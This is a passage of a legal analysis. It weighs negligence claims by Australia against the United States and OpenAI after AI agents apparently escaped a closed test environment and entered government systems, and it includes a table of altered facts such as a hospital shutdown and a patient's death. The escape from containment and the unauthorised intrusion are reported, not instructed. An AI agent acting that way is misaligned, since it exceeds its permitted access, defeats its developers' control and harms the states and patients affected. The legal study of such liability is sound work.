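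Patients have no claim worth bringing. Even if many of them were worried, Australian negligence law doesn't compensate for worry unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness.

Hugging Face would face the same questions about breach and damage, but it would not need international law, because it and OpenAI are both American companies. It has an advantage on breach because the agents escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI evidently saw a need to contain them, so the argument would be about why the containment failed.

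### Changing one fact

The table shows how each claim would probably be decided if one fact were different, assuming that the prevention duty covers digital harm and that OpenAI owed Australia a duty of care.

| Change | Claim against the United States | Claim against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails on knowledge and harm | Arguable breach, little to recover |
| OpenAI and a US agency had a warning in May | Still likely to fail on harm | Strong on breach, little to recover |
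| The agent shut down a hospital system and a patient died | Still likely to fail on knowledge | Substantial damages if Australia's lawyers or the family prove breach |
| OpenAI ignored a US licensing law | Depends on what the regulator knew | Stronger on breach, little to recover |

**A prior warning.** Suppose that in May agents in the same test programme had tried to enter another government's website, and that OpenAI's staff had reported it to their managers and to a US agency. P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, would be higher, and OpenAI could no longer call the break-in a surprise. The agency would have had a reason to ask questions before June. But the statistics would be no more valuable, so the warning wouldn't help a claimant establish harm or damages. If the staff had told only their managers, the United States' legal position would be no worse than if there had been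 no warning.

If a patient died, the death would clearly be significant harm and damage that negligence law compensates, so the patient's family would have a claim of their own. It wouldn't prove that OpenAI was careless. The judge would still consider the risk as it appeared before the test and whether better safeguards would have stopped the agent. The death would do even less to prove that Washington should have known. Still, this change to the facts would matter most to the claim against OpenAI, because the case for breach was already arguable and the damages would now be worth suing for.

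Suppose Congress had required developers to get a licence before letting an agent without safeguards onto the internet, and OpenAI never applied. If the regulator had inspected sensibly and didn't know about the violation, the law would help the United States show diligence. If the regulator knew and did nothing, Australia could prove both knowledge and a failure to enforce, and the remaining dispute would be about harm.

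In a claim against OpenAI, the missing licence would be good evidence of carelessness, but it might not have caused the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing licence didn't itself prove negligence, because it hadn't caused the injury, though unskilful treatment might have. Australia would likewise have to show that the regulator would have refused OpenAI a licence or required safeguards that would have stopped the agent.
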